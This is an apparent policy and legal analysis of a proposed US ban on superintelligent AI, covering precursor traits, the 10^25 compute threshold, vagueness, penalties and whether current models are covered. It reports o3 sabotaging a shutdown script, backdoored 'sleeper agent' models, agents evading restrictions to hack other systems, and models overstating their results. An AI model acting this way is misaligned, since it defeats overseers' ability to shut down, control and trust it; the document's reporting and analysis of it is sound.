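It is unclear how often a system would have to resist shutdown for the ban to cover it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow the shutdown. Reason magazine describes the ban as covering a system that "displays" a trait, and a single run might be enough for that. If it is, the ban would penalize careful companies, because more testing makes them more likely to observe resistance. If a model resists in 1 run out of 1,000, a company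 that runs 50 tests has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it, while one that runs 5,000 has a 99 percent chance.

### One trait is enough

The one-trait rule bars people from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system, so it covers many people outside AI companies. Investors and foundations fund systems. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model possesses it, and the cloud company that stores the copy arguably does too.

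The rule could also stop research meant to make AI safer. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. They found that standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, a useful warning that they couldn't have produced without building a deceptive model. Congress could solve this with an exemption for approved research, but press accounts of the bill don't mention one.

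The bill might unintentionally exempt the federal government's own systems. Reason reports that under the bill, "no person" may develop or possess a banned system. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute doesn't include the federal government. Unless the bill provides otherwise, the military might be free to build systems that its contractors could not.

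A list on which any one item is enough also multiplies mistakes. Suppose the new department runs six independent tests, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding the trait in a harmless system. The chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

In practice, the same systems would often fail several tests for the same reason, which would lower the figure. Requiring two or three traits together would prevent most of these errors, but it would also allow a system whose only dangerous ability was designing biological weapons. The sponsors could instead keep the one-trait rule for weapons and require a combination for traits such as deception and self-modification, which are common in harmless software.

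### What "could lead to" covers

If the six listed traits are only examples of what "could lead to" superintelligence, other traits could count too, and ordinary progress in AI could be illegal. Long-term memory would be an obvious candidate. In the ten-domain test, GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a model that could learn from one month to the next would have overcome one of the main obstacles to general ability.

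If the list is complete, the phrase might still limit it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that bluffed and beat leading professionals, and estimates that training it would cost less than $150 on rented computers. Pluribus can deceive humans, but its bluffing couldn't lead to superintelligence. A court could exempt it by requiring proof that a trait could lead to superintelligence *in the system at issue*. But if Congress has already decided that all six traits could do so, the prosecutor only has to show that Pluribus deceives people. The first reading is more sensible, though harder to enforce.

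Even for the first trait, the link to superintelligence is uncertain, because new ideas may become harder to find as research advances. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the return to software research, r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, the quality of AI software doubles r times. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research, so the effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Each doubling of quality then takes

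2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress runs away. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Eth and Davidson also examine whether shortages of computing power or the time needed to train new models could hold the process back.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by a Georgetown University research center that drew on a July 2025 workshop, recorded disagreement among experts about how far the automation of AI research could go. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The word "could" lets the bill apply despite this uncertainty, which is reasonable for a precaution against a catastrophe. But "could" is much less reasonable as the only limit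 on an open-ended list, since almost any improvement in AI could conceivably lead to superintelligence.

The bill does not define "recursive self-improvement". AISI uses the term for research that AI carries out with no human intervention. No company has reached that point, because people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If the term also covers AI helping to build better AI, the leading companies are already doing it. The bill may not need a definition if the term appears only in an introductory passage, because the legal restriction depends on the first trait.

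### Whether AI systems already automate AI research

A system has the first trait if it can either automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. There is much stronger evidence for acceleration than for automation.

In a redacted report of November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The report followed several months of investigation with deep access to the company. One measure of progress was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration, but not necessarily all of it, to AI's contribution to research. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

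The bill concerns how much AI itself raised the rate, and part of the doubling may have other causes. In relative terms, the rate rose from 1 to 2. If AI caused just over half of that increase, the rate without AI's contribution would have been just under 1.5, so AI raised it by about a third. If AI caused the whole increase, it doubled the rate. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives increases from about 13 percent to a tripling. These figures may be slightly low, since AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period.

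Whether a gain of a third is "great" is debatable, but Anthropic has set a comparable threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research plausibly explains the change. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A prosecutor could argue that what a company calls dramatic must also be great. The company could reply that it chose the threshold as an early warning, and that METR's range extends well below a doubling.

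METR's estimate also describes a company, while the bill restricts systems. Anthropic's researchers use several models and a lot of other software, and their own skill contributes to the result. If these together make research much faster, it isn't clear which of the models has the forbidden capacity. Perhaps every model that contributes substantially does, but if each contributes only a little, possibly none does.

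The evidence that AI can automate research without people is weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

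In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Neither this small test nor Epoch AI's, which covered only one invention, can establish a general limit, and both used models that companies have since surpassed. Still, the tests suggest that in mid-2026 AI was much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which were worth running or interpreting the results.

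These findings are compatible with METR's, because a company can progress much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still choose the direction. Reports from the companies are consistent with this. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

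| Reading of the first trait | Evidence from 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates some research tasks | Anthropic's 26 percent; the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Yes |
| Greatly accelerates research | METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress, mostly due to AI | Probably, if a gain of a third or more is great |
| Automates the whole process | Epoch AI's test; people still set priorities | No |

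The first reading covers too much. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le used one neural network to design others and tested 12,800 designs. This automated part of AI research years before ChatGPT, and few people would call it a precursor to catastrophe. The phrase "the process of" also suggests more than a single task. But under the third reading, the ban would apply too late, because a system able to do all AI research without people could start the runaway process that the sponsors want to prevent. A sensible rule would set a threshold between the two, perhaps a given share of the work or a measured rate of acceleration, but the quoted wording contains neither.

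### The sponsors' account of current models

In their September 23 press release, which Reason quotes, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities match traits listed in the bill. Reason concluded that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies are developing now.

The sponsors' evidence supports the hacking claim better than the research claim. In the incidents of summer 2026 that they cite, AI agents got around their developers' restrictions and broke into other companies' systems. Bilge and Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, also reported that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, in one of its models (Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*).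 That doesn't prove the model has this ability. The claim about automating research is true only if it means some of the work, or work that people direct.

The sponsors may intend to ban some current systems. In the September 3 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar described existing AI models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and called on Congress to ban systems "too powerful to control" immediately. Together, these statements amount to a call to ban models that already exist. That position is coherent, but the sponsors would have to defend it by pointing to the harm present models do, as well as the danger of superintelligence. The press release is evidence of what the sponsors want, but it has little legal weight, and courts would start with the statute's own words.

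### The 10^25 threshold

The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan. The rule of thumb for training compute shows what a model near that line looks like. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a larger sibling of the model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned, has about 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 operations

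That is about a fifth below the threshold. A model with 93 billion parameters trained on the same data would cross it. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Counting all its parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

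The first model known to have exceeded the threshold was GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is therefore close to the one in the 2023 appeal to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sanders quoted that appeal when explaining the data center bill. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and the number has certainly risen since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

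Crossing the line has also become affordable. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 6.9 million hours to reach it, which at $2 an hour comes to about $14 million. That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, but many startups could raise it. In October, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, made a similar objection to a different draft bill, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) described as Anthropic's work. He argued that the draft's threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The objection is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, because a startup that crossed its line would have to stop work.

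### The pause, the charter and the approval

In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar proposed ending the pause once the new regulator was "up and running" and had established clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Stan reports that the introduced bill has a stricter condition, that the department be *fully staffed*. Few federal agencies fill every post, so the pause could last indefinitely if this condition is read literally.

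Even with a willing administration, the pause would probably last more than a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. Rules can take much longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average. Congress could set a deadline for the first rules, but agencies often miss deadlines, and a late rule would only extend the pause.

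The reports don't make clear whether companies could retrain existing models during the pause. Suppose a company finds that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations helps people break into hospitals, and wants to fine-tune it to refuse. The extra training is tiny, but it produces a new version of a system above the threshold. If "development" includes such changes, the pause would prohibit the fix, and no department would exist yet to grant an exception. A short clause allowing changes that only reduce risk would help, though companies would be tempted to describe ordinary upgrades that way.

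Once the pause ended, the department would license the company as a whole by granting it a charter, much as a federal regulator charters a national bank. It would later decide on plans and releases for each system.

The final approval requirement may not cover internal use. Roll Call describes it as a condition for *public* deployment, whereas Cappelletti refers only to deployment. If Roll Call's description is exact, a company with an approved plan could use a finished model in its own research for months before seeking approval to release it. A model that greatly accelerated that research would fall under the precursor ban, which does cover internal use, but the company would know about the acceleration before anyone else, and perhaps no one else would find out.

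### Other laws that count operations

A threshold of 10^25 is not unusual, but other laws attach much lighter consequences to it, or set a higher one.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported | 10^25 operations or more | Pause, then charter and approval |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk," which brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
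| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | Federal testing program |

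At the same rental price, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so the state laws leave out most startups even without their revenue limits. The European Union chose the lower figure, but a company above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can add smaller models that do. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, subject to Congress's approval, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

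The stricter the consequence of crossing a threshold, the higher the threshold should usually be, because wrongly including a harmless model does more damage. A developer whose harmless model crosses the European threshold spends money on tests and paperwork, while under the Sanders–Casar bill it would have to stop work, perhaps for years. The sponsors can reply that the pause is meant to be broad because nobody yet knows which large models are dangerous. That is a fair argument for a short pause, but it weakens as the pause goes on.

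### What a compute threshold misses

The same amount of training compute produces better models every year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Better training methods can also bring a large improvement at once. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, although DeepSeek used only about a third of 10^25 operations to train it.

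A fixed compute threshold is also a poor guide to specialized dangers. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations of training compute. As a precaution, its developers left out viruses that infect people, plants and animals, but another team could train a similar model on those viruses and stay far below the threshold. A large video generator might cross the threshold without posing a comparable danger. The bill doesn't depend on the compute threshold alone, because the weapons trait in its precursor list would cover a DNA model that gave enough uplift.

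Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept many of the same weaknesses but defend thresholds as a first filter. A company can calculate its compute before training begins, outsiders can partly check the figure from chips and electricity, and large amounts of compute are expensive, so the rule mostly affects companies able to comply. They recommend using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then judging those models on what they can do.

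The Sanders–Casar bill partly follows that advice, because the department would examine each advanced system after the pause. During the pause, training compute alone would determine which systems are covered. It is hard to see what other criterion could work, since the department would not exist on the first day to test models, and companies can apply a numerical threshold themselves.

But the threshold would also become less effective during the pause. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves three times in two years, so a model trained with just under 10^25 operations at the end of a two-year pause would perform about as well as one trained with 8 × 10^25 at the start. Progress below the threshold might be slower, because some improvements come from experiments on very large models, which the pause would prevent. If it weren't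 slower, Congress would have to lower the threshold to keep the pause effective, and each reduction would stop work at smaller companies and universities.

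## Whether the definition is clear enough for a criminal law

An unclear definition does more harm in a criminal law than in most other laws, because someone who misreads it can go to prison. American courts can also strike down a criminal law for vagueness, which could make the ban unenforceable.

### The penalties and who faces them

In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for people and "the corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary doesn't specify a *mental state*, meaning what offenders must have known or intended. According to Reason, the criminal penalties in the introduced text cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Cappelletti reported that the 20-year maximum applies only "in some cases," so the bill may set lower limits for lesser violations.

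A corporate death penalty ends a company's legal existence. States charter most American companies, so a federal order dissolving one would be unusual. But the bill would also require AI companies to hold a federal charter, which the new department could presumably revoke. Similarly, the regulator of national banks has been able to end a bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction since 1992.

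Shutting down a company is hard to undo if the conviction turns out to be wrong. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005, because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then nearly all of its roughly 28,000 American employees had left.

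Under the usual American definition, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who orders a training run after seeing a forecast that the model has a 30 percent chance of qualifying as superintelligence could be reckless. An investor who never heard of the forecast probably wouldn't be, even though the ban on systems with precursor traits also covers funding.

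Schlangen, writing in Reason, counts the coverage of reckless violations among the bill's main faults. By itself, this is not much of a fault. States punish reckless killing, and a law limited to intentional violations would miss a company that never aimed at superintelligence but knowingly ran a serious risk of producing it. The criticism is stronger when the definition is unclear, because nobody can consciously disregard a risk without knowing what it is a risk of.

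The summary also covers attempts, for which federal courts usually require proof that a person meant to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. To show intent, a prosecutor could cite a company's public statements, even if the resulting model fell short of superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word," and Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs. The defense would answer that Altman and the bill mean different things by superintelligence, and it would quite possibly be right.

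*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues for going further, to *strict liability*, under which the government doesn't have to prove any mental state. Strict liability would be hard to combine with long prison terms. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that could fire automatically but said he hadn't known this. The Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that he knew, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison.

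Export controls, one of the essay's examples, are a better model. The government can fine a company for an illegal export without proving fault, but it can imprison people, for up to 20 years, only if they acted willfully. Under a similar rule, the department could stop or fine a developer who violated the ban by accident, but only those who did so knowingly could go to prison.

### What the Constitution requires

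The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that a vague criminal law violates this guarantee because it doesn't give people fair notice of what is illegal, and because it lets police and prosecutors decide whom to punish.

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) shows both problems. A California law required people who wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked. Officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it set no standard for what counted as credible and reliable, which left each officer to decide.

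In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law. Repeat offenders faced at least 15 years in prison if their earlier crimes included ones that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. The Court found that uncertainty about how to estimate the danger, combined with uncertainty about how much was enough, made the law too vague. It also held that a law can be too vague even if some conduct clearly violates it.

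In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), by contrast, the Court rejected a shop's challenge to an Illinois village's rule requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation because businesses can study the rules that apply to them and ask officials what they mean. The Court added that a mental-state requirement can reduce vagueness, especially the lack of notice, because it protects people who break a rule without realizing it. But the maximum fine was $500, and the Court said that criminal penalties call for more clarity than civil ones.

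In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague if people can't tell which fact the government has to prove. Difficulty in proving that fact does not make the law vague.

### The case against the first prong

Set out in steps, the vagueness argument against the comparison with human performance looks like this:

1. People must be able to tell from a criminal law roughly what it forbids.
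2. The first prong, as reported, does not specify which humans, which tasks or what margin.
3. Reasonable choices about these give opposite verdicts on the same system.
4. Courts have no principled way to choose among them.
5. The first prong is therefore too vague for a criminal law.

The sponsors could answer the first step by citing *Hoffman Estates*, since AI companies have plenty of lawyers. The case helps them a little, but it involved a $500 fine, which is far less severe than 20 years in prison. The argument is also weaker for a graduate student who downloads a model.

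On the second step, they could point out that criminal laws often use undefined standards, such as "reasonable" care. The Court has accepted such imprecise standards, but it struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that barred groups on sidewalks from behaving in a way "annoying" to passersby (*Coates v. Cincinnati*, 1971). Different things annoy different people, and the ordinance did not specify whose annoyance counted, just as "human performance" does not specify whose performance counts.

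The third step is hard to dispute. The hypothetical system that beats the median adult in five of ten domains becomes illegal if testers merge two kinds of memory into one. Supporters can still reply that every law has borderline cases. In an antitrust case, *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people often risk prison by misjudging a matter of degree. But the dispute here is also about which baseline to use. Comparing the same system with specialists instead of the median adult reduces its wins from five to two, so the choice of baseline changes the threshold itself.

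The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because courts prefer to narrow a vague law if they can find a clear core. When Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, challenged a law against depriving others of "honest services," the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks (*Skilling v. United States*, 2010). A court could likewise limit the first prong to systems that clearly outperform specialists in most fields, based on the word "superintelligence" and the tradition of reading unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

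That seems more likely than a court striking the prong down, though the missing list of fields would still be a problem. It would also leave the sponsors with a much narrower ban than the text suggests, and developers wouldn't know its limits until a case had gone through trial and appeal.

### The case against the second prong

The prong on disempowering humanity looks uncomfortably similar to the law in *Johnson*. A jury would have to imagine the system trying to take power, estimate its chance of success, and decide whether that chance was "sufficient," with no minimum probability to guide it.

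A prosecutor would reply that *Johnson* concerned an imaginary crime, whereas here the jury would judge a real model that experts can examine. The Court said in *Johnson* that laws can usually apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. That supports the prosecutor's point about the model, but the jury would still have to imagine the takeover and the resistance from governments and armies on which its success would depend.

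The sponsors could also cite *Williams* to argue that a prediction of takeover is merely difficult to prove. This answers only part of the objection, because the word "sufficient" also leaves the jury unsure how high a chance of success the prosecutor must prove. If the bill required "a better than even chance of success," the jury would at least know what to look for, however hard it was to find. A court could save the prong by reading that standard into it, but prosecutors could then hardly ever win.

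Recklessness adds another probability. Suppose "sufficient" means a 10 percent chance of success, and a 10 percent risk of building such a system is "substantial." A company could then be reckless for training a model with a 1 in 10 chance of having a 1 in 10 chance of taking over the world:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Many people would understandably want to outlaw a 1 percent risk to everyone's future. If Congress does so, it should choose the numbers itself, or at least say how to estimate them. If it leaves both to juries, different juries could convict one company and acquit another on identical evidence.

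The mental-state requirement also does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement, the main concern in *Kolender*. Several leading companies have models of similar ability, so under either prong a prosecutor could read the definition strictly for a company that had angered the White House and leniently for its rivals.

A court could strike down one prong of the definition and leave the other in force. The ban on precursor traits would probably hold up better in court than either prong because it names abilities that testers can look for, although it sets no numerical threshold for "greatly accelerate."

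### Who would decide what the words mean

The department could clarify the definition by issuing rules, but Roll Call's examples concern procedure, such as submitting plans and getting approval. The power to set procedures doesn't necessarily include the power to decide which systems are superintelligent.

The difference has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can give weight to an agency's reading if they find it persuasive. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within that power and properly explained its decision.

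An agency's view can count for little in a dispute about the scope of a criminal law. The federal firearms bureau had classified bump stocks, which let a rifle fire very fast, as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), decided two weeks before *Loper Bright*, the Court read the statute itself and disagreed, so devices that the bureau had treated as illegal for five years turned out to be legal. Similarly, if the AI department announced that "human" meant the median adult, companies might spend years obeying a reading that a court later rejected. If the department chose specialists instead, a court might still adopt the stricter median-adult baseline.

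Congress could prevent much of this with one sentence directing the department to define "human cognitive performance" by regulation. There is a good precedent in drug law, which lets the attorney general temporarily add a new substance to the list of illegal drugs after finding an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), and it accepted in *Hoffman Estates* that regulations can clarify an uncertain law.

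But rules take time to write. If the bans take effect as soon as the bill becomes law, as the pause would, there will not yet be a department to define anything. Developers would have only the words of the statute to go by for the first year or more.

### Knowing before training

Even a perfectly clear definition would leave the problem of timing, since developers can measure many abilities only after training.

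Developers can predict some of a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. But some abilities remained hard to forecast. On one test of reasoning about past decisions, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

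An imperfect forecast lowers the legal limit in practice. Suppose a company expects its next model to beat humans at 45 percent of tasks, and its forecasts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal curve, the model has about a 16 percent chance of passing 50 percent and becoming illegal. To reduce the chance to 1 percent, the company would have to aim for

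50 − 2.33 × 5 ≈ 38 percent

A cautious company would therefore stop far short of what the law allows, while a less cautious one would risk building a model that meets the definition of superintelligence. If its model turned out not to meet the definition, the company would have committed no completed crime, though it took the same risk as a company whose model did.

Companies can reduce the uncertainty by testing a model repeatedly during training and stopping when it gets close to meeting the definition. They still take a small risk each time they continue training, and the tests don't detect abilities that appear only when someone later adds tools or finds a better way to use the model.

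Hemp farmers have faced a similar problem. The 2018 farm law treated cannabis plants as legal hemp only if they contained no more than 0.3 percent THC, the chemical that makes people high. A farmer can't measure the THC in a plant that hasn't grown yet. The law and its regulations required that crops be tested shortly before harvest and disposed of if they were over the limit. Negligent farmers did not face criminal charges, and the rules did not count farmers as negligent if they had taken reasonable care and the crop stayed under 1 percent.

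A similar safe harbor for AI would protect a developer who tested regularly, stopped at the first sign of trouble, reported the model and locked it away. This would be fairer than making possession a crime as soon as the results come in, and it would encourage testing, which developers might otherwise avoid if their liability depended on what they knew. But an illegal hemp crop stays in its field until someone destroys it, whereas a model that really could disempower humanity might not stay locked away. Shielding its developer from prison would not protect anyone else from the model.

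Under the bill, the department would also review plans before development. This review can change who bears the legal risk, but it can't remove the uncertainty, because officials would rely on the same forecasts as the company. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court let a company defend itself by showing that official regulations had misled it into believing its discharges into a river were legal. A developer with an approved plan could make a similar argument about the training run. The argument would be much weaker as a defense for keeping or using a model that turned out far more capable than the developer had predicted in the plan.

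Plan review would work better in stages, with approval to train up to a certain point, then tests, then a decision about whether to continue. Developers of smaller models would still need another solution, because the reported review covers advanced systems but the two bans have no minimum size.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, the main American law on the subject, sets a higher penalty for that, 25 years to life. A separate law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a terrorist group's nuclear weapons program. Both laws require a knowing or willful act, while the sponsors' bill carries a similarly severe penalty without that requirement.

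| | Atomic Energy Act | Sanders–Casar bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | Plutonium, and uranium enriched in particular isotopes; a weapon is a device that uses atomic energy and has a weapon's purpose | Performance compared with humans, or the ability to disempower humanity |
| Adding to the definition | The regulator can add materials, with the president's written consent and a waiting period in Congress | No reported power to add to it |
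| Mental state | Knowing for weapons, willful for unlicensed material | Reckless or intentional |
| Maximum prison term | Life for weapons; usually 10 years for unlicensed material | 20 years |

The nuclear definitions work because a laboratory can check them. It can measure how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235, and two laboratories will get nearly the same answer. Regulators can then build precise rules on top. The strictest American security requirements, for example, start at 5,000 grams of weapons-usable material by this formula:

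grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

A company can calculate that sum before it accepts a delivery. Two kilograms of plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is enough to reach the limit.

Before adding a material, the regulator must find that the material can release substantial amounts of atomic energy and that adding it serves national security. The law therefore covers a new material only after a public decision that names it.

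The lawyer's essay is only partly right that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons without defining the term. Inspectors make the ban workable by tracking materials, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The AI bill could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a measurable quantity that helps enforce it.

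Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium, and a developer can calculate it in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks," but its proposed agreement would limit training compute, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model had reached that level.

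Compute is a worse measure than grams of plutonium, though, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, while a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1954. An AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act would therefore need a list that changes more often. Congress could direct the department to publish specific tests, each with a named human comparison group, a passing score and rules about tools and time. The department could add a test after finding that the ability it measures contributes to a loss of control, and each new test would apply only to models trained after it was added. Only people who knowingly built or kept a model that passed, or who deliberately avoided testing a model, would face prison.

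Such a list would give developers the notice that the present wording lacks, but they could train a model to fail a published test while keeping the ability it measures. The department could keep the exact questions secret and publish only the skill, the comparison group and the score, as licensing exams for doctors do. It would also need a civil power to halt a model that seemed dangerous but didn't reach the score on any test, because the list would cover only abilities that somebody had thought to measure.

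## Whether ChatGPT and other current models would be covered

GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model in ChatGPT in December 2026, would probably be illegal under the bill as introduced. The clearest reason is that the bill bans six precursor characteristics, and Astra very likely has at least one of them. Astra may also count as superintelligence, but that is less certain. OpenAI could keep offering ChatGPT by running it on a weaker model.

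The table shows whether each of seven systems meets each test. Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest public model, and Gemini 4 Neon is the version of Gemini 4 that Google released on November 18. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Llama 3.1 8B is a small chatbot model that Meta published in 2024, Stockfish is a chess engine, and AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In these verdicts, "human" means the median adult, and each system has the tools it normally uses.

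| System | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range (September 3 summary) | Exceeds humans in most domains (introduced text, as reported) | Could disempower humanity | Has a precursor trait | 10^25 operations or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Very likely | Almost certainly |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Very likely | Almost certainly |
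| Gemini 4 Neon | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Likely | Almost certainly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably | Unclear | No | Yes, hacking | Unclear |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arguably | Probably not | No | Only if any deception counts | No |
| Stockfish | No | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | No | Only if slight weapons uplift counts | No |

### Evidence that the leading models exceed people

Phan and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from questions that experts wrote in their own fields, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. They kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and the best model in their paper scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

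A typical adult would get almost none of these questions right, and no single expert could answer most of them. But a panel of the specialists who wrote the questions would score close to 100 percent, apart from any mistakes in the answer key. Fable 5.2's score is therefore far above the median adult's and about 26 points below the panel's.

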